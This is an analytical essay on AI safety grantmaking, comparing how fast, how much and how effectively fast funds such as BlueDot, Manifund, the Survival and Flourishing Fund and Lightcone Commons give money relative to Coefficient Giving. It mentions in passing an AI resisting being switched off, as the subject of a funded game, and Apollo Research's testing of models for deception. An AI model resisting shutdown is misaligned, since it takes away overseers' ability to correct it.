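Coefficient Giving has chosen to delegate some of its small grants. Its *Career development and transition funding* describes a programme that paid for graduate study, unpaid internships and independent study for people moving into work on catastrophic risks. People in any country could apply, and Coefficient aimed to review applications within six weeks. In May 2026 BlueDot began evaluating applications jointly with Coefficient, which still made the final decisions. According to Manifund, BlueDot took over the programme on 4 September, with a grant from Coefficient to support the work.

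The researcher fits BlueDot's programme fairly well. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who can work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. She would have to send weekly updates and return any unspent money if she found a full-time job. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists Seed Grants of the same size for new projects and organisations. BlueDot has made 19 of these, totalling $1.5 million. Project Tailwind's lower limit is $200,000, so a founder could start with a Seed Grant and then move on to Project Tailwind.

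The handover changed who can get money. BlueDot generally doesn't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, and there are more than 20 countries, including China and India, where it can't send money. Coefficient profiles four past recipients, two of whom used a grant for a degree. One of them, Alexandra Souly, left a software job for a master's in machine learning and now tests models at the UK's AI Security Institute. BlueDot thinks a degree usually isn't the most direct route into the field. It may be right, but applicants who disagree can no longer apply to Coefficient's programme instead.

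Delegates can also expand faster than their standards can be checked by outsiders.

BlueDot Impact wrote in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that it had kept its bar the same or even raised it while widening the scope of its smallest grants, but it gave no figures.

Coefficient Giving evidently doesn't expect its own staff to choose every grant. Resolution's grant includes a small regranting budget for alignment research elsewhere. Coefficient is delegating on a larger scale in global health, where its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds" offers $200,000 to more than $50 million to people who would run new funds that make grants to others. Coefficient hopes each fund will eventually attract and spend at least $100 million from other donors.

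### One bar and one set of blind spots

A foundation that hires more staff still judges proposals by one standard. Coefficient says it will keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. If an organisation's next project falls just below Coefficient's standard, more staff there would only speed up the refusal, but a second funder with a slightly lower standard could pay for the project.

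The team may also share blind spots. One reader of the recruitment post, who works on human intelligence amplification, asked a couple of people at Coefficient whether it was worth applying for a job and got no reply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund dedicated a round to human self-enhancement in 2026. A busy employer not replying is weak evidence of a blind spot, but the contrast shows how much an unusual field can gain from a second funder.

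In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research. A commenter replied that ambition isn't enough, and that research on the inner workings of AI models had probably been bad for the field overall because the people doing it could have done something more useful. Having funders with different views would at least keep all the money from going to one side of that argument.

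### If fast funds doubled or closed

These views lead to different predictions about what would happen if the fast funds had twice as much money, or none.

| View | Fast funds double | Fast funds close |
|---|---|---|
| Insight is scarce | Little changes unless the new money goes to people who notice what others miss | Little changes if those people can still direct money in another way |
| Founders are scarce, and small grants produce more of them | More new organisations appear within a few years | Established organisations carry on, but large funders later run short of new ones |
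| A large team can do the job | Total funding hardly changes, and more grants overlap | Coefficient and its delegates fund most of the good applicants instead |

The last row's claim about the total is correct. Manifund expects the Transformative AI Fund, BlueDot and its own platform to give a combined $23 million or so in 2026, which is roughly what Coefficient committed every two days in August. But EA Funds' prediction is about how many organisations start, and a few million dollars in first grants could greatly affect that number.

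The Long-Term Future Fund's drop to 20 grants in 2025 is a partial test of whether small grants produce founders. If they do, fewer new organisations should reach the large funders a year or two later, unless someone else replaced the grants. BlueDot began making grants on a large scale in 2026, which will make any dip harder to see. BlueDot's growth also doesn't show that the field can manage without fast funds, because BlueDot is itself a fast fund, and Coefficient is paying it to make small grants.

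## How fast the money moved, how much, and what it added

BlueDot answers its smallest grant requests in about five days, while applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026 waited more than five months. Coefficient Giving's open calls fall between the two, so only some of these schemes are faster than a foundation.

### How long applicants wait

Funders usually publish either a target or an average turnaround time, but not both. The table lists decision and payment times separately because applicants can't spend a grant until it is paid.

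| Route | Stated time to a decision | Observed time to a decision | Payment after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | About 5 months from the deadline | 161 days from the deadline | — |
| Speculation grant | 1 week at the earliest, no upper limit | — | About 20 business days for a charity |
| Manifund regrant | No set time | — | Under a week at best |
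| BlueDot Rapid Grants | — | 5 days on average | — |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | — | 12 days on average | — |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 4 weeks | — | — |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6 to 8 weeks, with a warning of longer waits | — | — |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | — | Median of 29 days | — |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months from the deadline | At most 70 days for one grantee | About a month |
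| Lightcone Commons direct grants | 1 to 2 weeks, as a goal | — | — |
| Coefficient Giving's open calls | Within 3 months | — | Median of 22 days for an individual in 2024 |

The shortest times in the table measure different things. Manifund's "under a week" is a best case counted from when a regrantor recommends the grant, so it excludes the time a researcher spends finding a willing regrantor. BlueDot's figures are averages counted from the application, which makes them more useful to a researcher. If she needs $50,000 within a month, a Career Transition Grant is probably her best chance, because Rapid Grants are limited to $20,000.

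A fund can also decide quickly and still give out little money. Manifund's Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, aims to decide within about a week. According to Manifund, the fund made five grants worth $140,000 in the five months after it launched in April 2026. BlueDot, by contrast, made 104 Rapid Grants worth $468,000 in 17 days that October.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's one week is a minimum. Speculators can wait until 14 days after the round's deadline to see who else has applied, and logistical problems can delay a grant further. Speculators seem to approve much of this money around the deadline. The fund's staff, replying to *SFF is very suboptimal*, said Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, when the main round's deadline was 22 April. That is more than all the speculation grants in the published results for 2025. An applicant who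 ran out of money in November may have found Speculators much less active.

### What a deadline adds to the wait

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* promised recommendations in September, and they appeared on 30 September. Measuring the fund's speed from the application deadline, however, leaves out the time an applicant spends waiting for that deadline.

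People who become ready to apply on a random day of the year wait, on average, half the gap between deadlines plus the time it takes to get a decision. With one round a year and 161 days of review, the average wait is about 11 months. With a round every three months and two months of review, as Lightcone Commons planned at launch, it is about three and a half months. Speculation grants and direct grants exist largely to shorten these waits.

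One reader of the Lightcone Commons launch post made a similar calculation and complained of waits of two to five months. Oliver Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months, and that monthly rounds could later cut it to two or three weeks. He expected the platform to become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin.

Monthly rounds alone wouldn't achieve an average wait of three weeks. For its second round, the platform set a cutoff three weeks before the round closes. If it keeps that gap, the average wait with monthly rounds would be about five weeks, two for the cutoff and three for the decision. Evaluators would have to finish in less than a week to bring the average to three.

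The first round came close to its target. Applications closed on 23 August, and on 1 November Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that funders on the platform had decided to give it $275,000. Recipients should then get their money within about a month.

### Slow tails and slow payments

The Long-Term Future Fund's median reply time was 29 days, but some applicants waited much longer. In the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues give acceptance rates of 37.4% for all applications and 50% for those that remained after desk rejections, which are refusals without a full assessment. These rates imply that the fund desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

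Those refusals were probably quick. If the median includes them and they all took less than 29 days, only about a third of the applicants who got a full assessment heard back in that time. That would help explain why the mean across the fund's history was 54 days.

Although applicants complained about delays during those 16 months, the fund paid out $12.16 million, or about $760,000 a month. That was nearly eight times its 2025 rate of about $96,000 a month.

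Payment can take longer than the decision. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 recommendations, which totaled $34.33 million, recipients had already received $6.15 million through speculation grants. About $18.5 million was still unpaid. The other $9.71 million consisted of matching pledges, including $0.88 million in speculation grants that recipients hadn't yet collected.

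Early grants also varied widely as a proportion of the amount later recommended. In 20 of the 82 recommendations that followed a speculation grant, the early grant was at least half of the amount recommended. In 18 others, it was less than a tenth. The research group PIBBSS, for example, received $20,000 early and a recommendation of just over $1 million, nearly all of it as a matching pledge. Applicants like PIBBSS still had to wait for most of the fund's money.

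### Foundations that are nearly as quick

Coefficient promises a decision within three months for its current open calls, which cover training programmes, events and similar work, and the typical wait could be shorter. For people it already wants to fund, it can decide in weeks, as it did with Resolution. Lightcone Commons tells prospective donors that the average charitable grant application takes six months or more, but that is a poor baseline for AI safety given how quickly Coefficient can decide.

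Smaller foundations also run quick open calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Astralis promised a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, for grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million. The Transformative AI Fund aims for the same speed, but its grants are smaller. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September, aims to give applicants a decision or invite them to a call within 21 days.

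The fast schemes therefore have their clearest advantage in small grants to people no foundation was already trying to fund. BlueDot makes many of these grants, and makes them quickly. Speculators and regrantors can be just as quick, but applicants can't count on it.

### Yearly totals beside Coefficient's

Manifund's funder bulletin is the main source for how much each scheme gives. Manifund is an interested party because it competes for donors and appears in its own list. It warns that many numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row because funders often give to one another. The 2026 figures below are forecasts or expected totals as of 1 November.

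| Scheme | 2025 | As a share of Coefficient's $409 million | 2026, expected | As a share of Coefficient's $1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 8.6% | $64 million | 6.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 3.7% | $40 million | 4.0% |
| Manifund | $5.9 million | 1.4% | $8 million | 0.8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | 0.3% | $4 million | 0.4% |
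| BlueDot Impact | under $0.01 million | 0.0% | $11 million | 1.1% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0.0% | $45 million | 4.5% |
| Total | $57 million | 14% | $172 million | 17% |

Coefficient's $409 million is uncertain, because it combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more generally, and because Coefficient's public database leaves out some large grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also pays for things other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the recommended organisations based on their websites and put about 86% of the money under AI. That would make the fund's AI grants about $29.5 million, which is 7% of $409 million and 9% of $324 million.

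Much of the $57 million also moved slowly. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row includes only its $7.7 million of speculation grants, the total for 2025 falls to about $30 million, or 7% of Coefficient's giving. Half of that $30 million comes from a fund about which very little is public.

### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. By its own account, it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants. It has no open application, and on 1 November its website read "Coming Soon".

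Zhang does this with about one full-time employee. If the fund gives $40 million in 2026, that is about $40 million per employee, compared with about $13 million at Coefficient. Lightcone Commons expects to move $45 million with about two full-time employees and fifteen part-time evaluators. Zhang's record would be strong evidence that one trusted person can replace much of a foundation's process, if outsiders could check it.

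Readers mostly can't check AISTOF's reported giving against individual grants. The $40 million figure comes from private communications with Manifund, while Manifund's own database of AI safety grants estimates $25 million for the same year. The database puts the fund's giving since 2023 at $47 million, but it lists individual grants for only 9% of that, about $4 million, and gives the rest as a lump estimate. The itemized amount is close to the $4.5 million that AISTOF sent through its public Manifund account in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026.

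Some of AISTOF's money also passes through other pools. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names AISTOF among the backers of the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. That project drew more than 800 applications and announced 60 grantees in its first round. The institute doesn't say how much of the £27 million came from AISTOF, so adding the two funds' totals counts that amount twice.

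### Where the extra money came from in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, after estimating $14 million to $28 million. In 2025, it recommended $34.33 million after estimating $10 million to $20 million. These two large overshoots suggest that the fund's estimates are cautious, so the gap isn't good evidence that evaluators found far more good projects than they expected.

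The whole increase between the 2025 and 2026 rounds came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune already funds Coefficient. He is paying for $29.03 million of the 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, who paid for all of the 2025 round, is paying for the other $34.10 million, slightly less than he paid the year before.

Tallinn's total giving may still have grown, because he also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons and is funding three themed rounds whose results were still pending in November. But the main round's history fits the same explanation. Tallinn was by far the fund's main donor, and its yearly totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The fund's procedure could handle much more money, and did as soon as someone provided it.

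The extra money went out in larger grants and through a few people. The number of recommendations rose from 88 to 115, and their average size rose from $390,000 to about $549,000. Main Track evaluators directed $13.49 million, less than in 2025, while Freedom Track evaluators directed $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The amount of money moved nearly doubled, but evaluators had more applications to read and said they were short of time, so each dollar probably got less scrutiny.

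Other totals in the table overlap in the same way. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and it later gave another grant for the career programme that BlueDot took over. Moskovitz planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. AISTOF gave $2.8 million through Manifund by 1 November, so that money appears in both rows.

Leaving out all of these, including every dollar of BlueDot's grants, cuts the 2026 total from $172 million to about $124 million, or 12% of Coefficient's giving. This probably removes too much, because BlueDot has other donors. The same correction for 2025 removes only $1.75 million and leaves the total at 13.5% of Coefficient's giving. Still, the fast schemes appear to have grown relative to Coefficient, from 14% to 17%, only when money from Coefficient or its main donor is counted. The independent part more than doubled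 in dollars, but so did Coefficient's own giving.

### New, earlier and replacement money

How much a grant added depends on whether and when someone else would have made it, which totals don't show. Suppose a regrantor pays the researcher $50,000 in month one. If nobody else would ever have paid her, the whole grant is new money for her project. If a foundation would have paid her in month four, the grant gets her the money three months earlier. If another regrantor was about to pay her the same week, the grant just replaces that person's money.

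Replacement money can still do good, because the other regrantor now has $50,000 to spend on something else. Suppose her project does 3 units of good per dollar, and the next project on the other regrantor's list does 2. The grant then adds 100,000 units of good instead of 150,000. If the other regrantor has no next project and leaves the money unspent, the grant adds nothing for now.

The best evidence on how much money only arrived earlier comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which deducts each speculation grant from what the round later recommends. Of the $7.67 million in speculation grants in its published 2025 results, $7.08 million fell within the evaluators' recommendations. On paper, then, 92% of the money reached recipients sooner without raising their totals. The other $0.59 million raised totals beyond what the evaluators recommended, as did any speculation grant to a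 project that the round later turned down.

Speculation grants are hard to defend as additional money, because the grants that were clearly additional in the fund's own accounts are also the ones that failed the evaluators' test. The defence has to rest on speed, and on projects that would have closed or never started if they had waited for the round. The accounts can't identify those projects, because a project saved by an early grant looks the same as one that would have survived anyway.

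The value of paying grants early depends on how quickly research loses value when it is delayed. If safety research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, a project that starts five months late keeps about 91% of its value. Paying $7.08 million five months early therefore adds as much value as $0.6 million in new grants. If the research loses half its value each year, the gain is equivalent to about $1.8 million in new grants. Both gains are much smaller than the announced sums.

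When the Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed EA Grants, an earlier programme it had run, it assumed that projects it funded would otherwise probably have received a later grant from Open Philanthropy. The charity had distributed about £600 per hour of staff time, and estimated that Open Philanthropy distributed around £20,000 per hour. It thought this comparison had limitations, and small grants may well need more staff time per pound. But if the projects would have been funded anyway, the staff's work only got the money to them some months sooner.

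A new scheme's total can also include money that applicants already had. Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran rounds at the same time in 2023, with similar applicants and the same largest funder, Tallinn. Speculation grants had already covered some of what Lightspeed recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counted this money as recommended by Lightspeed but distributed by itself or the company that runs it, so two schemes could count the same payment.

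### When another funder steps back

Replacement is harder to measure because it happens when a funder decides not to give. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives $500,000 to an organisation that Good Ventures would have funded in full, Good Ventures can give $500,000 less. Tallinn has then in effect paid for something else that Moskovitz wanted to fund.

Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that evaluators neglected this. He partly blames the software for not drawing attention to it, and he doesn't estimate how much money was involved. Evaluators could find out by asking Coefficient, but without an arrangement for sharing this information, most have to guess.

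Lightcone Commons is designed to have funders split the cost of any project they both want, so each funder's money replaces some of the other's. The project gets no more than it would have got from one of them alone. The benefit comes from what the funders do with the money they save, and from donors who give more because they expect others to pay their share.

The platform may have attracted some donors of that kind. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on others contributing as much. But about $19 million of the roughly $24 million on the first list of funders was to come from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, who were all already giving to AI safety. The expected total then rose to about $45 million. On 1 November the site named six funders but gave amounts for only two, so it didn't show whether the extra $20 million came from new donors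 or from the same ones giving by a different route.

### Apollo Research and the regrants before and after it

Three Manifund regrantors, Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, gave $335,000 to Apollo Research between August and December 2023. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had launched that May with eight people. It already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund lists the grant among its greatest successes but concedes that Apollo's existing funding makes it less exciting than some of the others.

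The regrants made up about 14% of Apollo's early money. If each of the eight people cost $200,000 a year, the first $2 million would have lasted 15 months and the regrants would have added another two and a half. So Apollo would almost certainly have started without them. The extra money may have let it hire sooner, or it may have replaced money the larger funders would otherwise have given next time.

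Manifund estimates the grant's return as an investor would, by comparing its size with the amount Apollo later raised. An investor profits from a company's growth even if the company never needed the money. A donor's grant matters only if it changed something, so this method gives too much credit to grants to projects that were already well funded.

Manifund's advice to regrantors would have discouraged the Apollo grant. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund says that large funders should already know about an organisation that has raised $1 million or more, and that neither it nor its donors are keen to replace Open Philanthropy's money. It also prefers funding a training programme's students to funding the programme itself.

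Some of its other early grants fit that advice much better, and it is much easier to believe that they gave recipients money they would not otherwise have had. Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger gave $38,000 to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which was then running on about $35,000 a year and had never had outside funding. The grant let its founder spend less time on paid consulting. Joseph Bloom had been doing independent research for six months when two regrantors gave him $25,000, which paid for another six months.

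The 2025 cycle contains grants of both kinds. Forethought received the most from regrantors, $365,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $103,000 for it in its 2025 round. The fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which got at least $50,000 from regrantors. Together, the two organizations received about a fifth of the money regrantors gave in that cycle. A large funder's support doesn't prove that a regrant was unnecessary, though. One of Forethought's regrantors thought it was still somewhat short of money, and its regrants came to more than three times what the fund had recommended.

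## What became of the funded projects

A grant that no other funder would have made still does no good if the project achieves nothing. Few people have checked how funded projects in this field turned out, and nobody has published a comparison of outcomes between fast and slow funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund compares speculation grants with later recommendations, but this shows only whether two sets of grantmakers agreed, usually before the projects had results.

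### Twenty-three grants from 2018 and 2019

The broadest outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Nuño Sempere, who later became a Manifund regrantor, quickly searched Google and two web forums for each grantee and graded the project against expectations. He skipped five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest, leaving 23 grants.

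| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere himself puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, slightly lower than either figure. The bigger uncertainty is the six projects in the last row, which has more money than any other. If all six succeeded, the success rate by number of grants would be 74%. Sempere first assumed that silence meant failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

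Sempere published only two of his assessments in full. One was of Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at around 7 cents a view and graded the grant "more successful than expected", while admitting that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers or donors. The other was of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere found this hard to check without knowing Russian and graded the grant "as successful as expected".

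He showed the other assessments to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't check 21 of the 23 grades. He thought a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong.

The grades also don't measure the size of a project's impact. A small workshop that went to plan gets the same grade as a project that changed the field. Supporters of fast funding say a few great successes produce most of the good, but this table can't be used to test that claim, because one of the six grants in the top row could have mattered more than the other 22 together. Sempere also didn't review any rejected applicants. He noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the rest. If that holds generally, the career changers whom fast funds often support would be less likely to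 succeed.

### The game that never appeared

The Long-Term Future Fund grew quickly after 2019, so the old grades are weak evidence about its later grants. The public evidence on those later grants is mostly anecdotal. *Review of past grants* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, followed up a $100,000 grant made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games. The company was to make a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. The post found no trace of the game almost two years later.

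The grantmaker who had assessed the application replied that it was a bad grant in retrospect, although the developer might still publish something. The grantmaker added that the fund made it when FTX-era funding was at its peak and good opportunities were very hard to find. Critics of fast money would predict a bad grant in those conditions. The grantmaker defended the decision by arguing that most software startups also produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a good engineer's time at market rates.

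One failure can't establish a failure rate. The writer mentioned numerous other cases, many of them even worse, but didn't list or count them.

Readers disagreed even about the impact of a finished project, *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One reader knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and saw almost no lasting effect. Another had played it months before reading the book that changed their priorities, and thought the game had made the book easier to understand. The grantmaker knew several people who had learned safety ideas from the game and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. This much disagreement among informed people about a famous game suggests that a single reviewer's grade for an obscure research project is highly uncertain.

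Another reader had examined EA Funds in 2022 and found that it had received roughly $50 million in donations without ever publishing an assessment of its grants' results. The reader hadn't known about Sempere's review until someone pointed it out, but thought that a review of two dozen grants from one fund didn't change the conclusion much. EA Funds asks grantees for a progress report every six months, so it has at least some of the information an assessment would need.

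### What donors had to rely on

Many donors relied on the advice of Giving What We Can. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it named the Long-Term Future Fund a top-rated fund and gave it half of the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. It found that the Long-Term Future Fund attracted good applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them, and could use a lot more money. It also thought the managers recorded too little of their reasoning and answered applicants too slowly.

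Giving What We Can reviewed how the Long-Term Future Fund made decisions. It spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, much of that on planning and correspondence. It knew of no clearly better option for donors, but it had looked at only one other fund in the area, run by Longview, and found no justifiable reason to prefer either. A donor could reasonably conclude from the review that competent people ran the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, but the review did not establish whether the fund's grants had worked.

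By late 2026, both funds that Giving What We Can had relied on were closing, including Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements for evaluation, but only one was ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It hoped to finish that evaluation by December.

Other evaluations, including that of the Transformative AI Fund, must wait until early 2027. Until then, some or all of the donations made to the Risks and Resilience Fund from October 2026 will stay in the account. Giving What We Can prefers this delay to a less informed decision, and it accepts that the new evaluations may not find any fund it can rely on. The best-known adviser for ordinary donors in this area therefore has no evaluated AI safety fund to suggest at a time when AI company employees are about to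 have far more to give.

### Manifund reviews its own grants

Manifund has written more about its results than any other fast funder, in two reviews by its own staff. In the 2026 review, staff looked for successes. The table lists the seven projects named in that review, with the outcomes Manifund reports.

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---:|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Grew into an organisation and merged into Resolution in 2026 |
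| Rob Long | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI a year later, which has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Built tools for studying the inside of AI models, which DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Released SAE Lens, a widely used software library for the same kind of research |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Became the standard test in research on making AI models forget dangerous knowledge |
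| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

The grants differ in how directly they led to these outcomes. The WMDP grant paid consultants to help write the 3,600 questions about weapons and cyberattacks that make up the benchmark. Bloom released SAE Lens during the months that his grant paid for. Long's five weeks of research led less directly to Eleos AI, which later carried out the first welfare evaluation officially commissioned by an AI company, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", and it may well have kept him in the field, but a great deal happened between the grant and Eleos's work.

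Neuronpedia also started as an idea for a game. Its founder dropped the game and built research tools instead, so a reviewer judging the project against its original proposal would have marked it as a failure. The comparison with Lone Pine Games supports making small first grants. Neuronpedia's game cost $2,500 to try and turned into something better, while Lone Pine's cost $100,000 and had produced nothing anyone could find.

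Richardson's 2025 review is more candid, and tentative throughout. Richardson picks three favourites and three poor fits. The first favourite is Timaeus, because its papers had shown that its research agenda, on how structure forms inside a model during training, was worth pursuing. The second is ChinaTalk, which had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. The third, Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research, did a bit worse than hoped. It got about half as many upvotes as the previous edition, and a planned report for policymakers wasn't produced. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded it, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

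Richardson's objections to the three poor fits went beyond the money these organisations already had:

- Epoch AI's proposal for a new benchmark was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it, and Richardson worried that such benchmarks help companies build more capable AI.
- The Center for AI Safety got $250,000 for a publication called AI Frontiers. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the center and is the publication's editor-in-chief.
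- SaferAI was growing fast under relatively inexperienced leaders. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, still stood by it and said that very few other policy groups in the EU had made any headway.

None of these is an assessment of results. Hendrycks objected to the inclusion of AI Frontiers because it had launched only two weeks earlier. He suggested that Richardson instead consider his WMDP grant, as a similar one that had had time to produce results. A year later, Manifund listed WMDP among its greatest successes, so the kind of grant that looks like a poor use of regranting can evidently turn out well.

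Together the two reviews cover 11 of the 201 projects that Manifund counts. Those 11 received about a quarter of the $5.1 million that regrantors have given. Neither review reports outcomes for the other 190, some of which are only months old, though many date from 2023 and 2024. Neither review names a project that failed outright, although a programme that sets out to take risks has probably had some failures.

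### Timaeus as an investment

Manifund also argues that the Timaeus grant alone justified everything its regrantors have spent. To show this, Manifund treats Timaeus as a startup and its donors as investors:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from regrantors and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million.
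3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to $7.6 million, compared with a total regranting budget of $5.2 million to date.

Manifund says it counts all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the imaginary company every year. The arithmetic is correct, but small changes to the inputs change the result a lot.

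| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---:|
| As published | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit for Resolution's grant | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million that Resolution is certain to receive | $5.2 million |
| Later donors dilute earlier ones, at a fifth of the company a year | $3.9 million |
| Every dollar given in 2023 and 2025 earns equal credit | $1.1 million |

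The dilution row corrects an omission. A company that raises money usually issues new shares, which shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. If donors bought a fifth of Timaeus in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would keep 51% of their original fraction (0.8³). Dilution above about 12% a year brings the stake's value below $5.2 million.

The last row gives all funders equal credit per dollar. Coefficient gave Timaeus two grants in 2025, of about $2 million and $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists one for $1,557,000, which is probably the smaller of the two. Including the 2023 donations, Timaeus received at least $4.1 million, of which the regrantors supplied 3.5%. Equal credit per dollar probably gives the regrantors too little credit, because the first money arrived when Timaeus had no other research funding. The published version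 gives the early donors too much, because it doesn't reduce their return to account for the money that kept Timaeus going.

A deeper problem is that the $32 million is what one funder has agreed to spend on Resolution, whereas a startup's valuation at least reflects what investors expect to earn from it. The return will still be 53-fold if Resolution's research fails completely. Later funding is some evidence of quality, since Coefficient's staff examined the team closely before committing so much, but it reflects a single funder's forecast, made before Resolution had done the work.

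Richardson thought the regrants had probably only brought Timaeus forward by some months. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, is "pretty sure" that early public support played a significant role in winning the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant. Austin Chen remembers regrantors hesitating over Timaeus because everyone thought it was obviously good and nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. Timaeus is therefore less likely to have depended on any one regrantor's private knowledge.

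If the regrants bought only a head start, a donor can value that head start directly. Assuming it was four months and, as before, that safety research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the head start preserved about 7% of the value. If Timaeus's share of Resolution is worth $32 million, that comes to $2.3 million, or 16 times what the regrantors gave. So the grant may have been excellent even on this much more careful calculation, but its value no longer covers the cost of the whole programme.

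Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023), written when the grants were new, named $310,000 for Apollo Research the "grant of the month". Hoogland's project, then at $112,000, was one of the other new grants. Manifund now estimates a return of about tenfold on Apollo, far below the figure for Timaeus.

A funder that makes many grants may have one big success by luck. If every project had a 1% chance of ending up inside a huge organisation, regardless of who chose it, a funder that backed 100 projects would have a 63% chance of at least one such success. This objection weakens the calculation more as a forecast than as an account of the past. If Timaeus did more good than all the regrants cost, the programme was worth its cost, unless some other grant did serious harm. But a donor deciding whether to support regranting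 in 2027 would be funding the next hundred projects, and needs to know whether regrantors choose better than chance.

### Programme directors who overruled their reviewers

Other fields have better data on what happens when one person can overrule a panel. Goldstein and Kearney (*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, 2024) studied ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Usually two to four outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5. A programme director then recommends which proposals to fund and may ignore the scores. The agency's head nearly always accepts the recommendations.

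Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. They called a project "promoted" if its average score was too low for it to be funded by rank alone. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished, 55% were promoted. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%, so the reviewers had some influence, but not much. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose the ones reviewers disagreed about. Directors also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers had called "creative".

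The measures of success were publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress such as private investment. Three-quarters of the finished projects had at least one of these, and 8% had all three. On average, the promoted projects did as well as the others.

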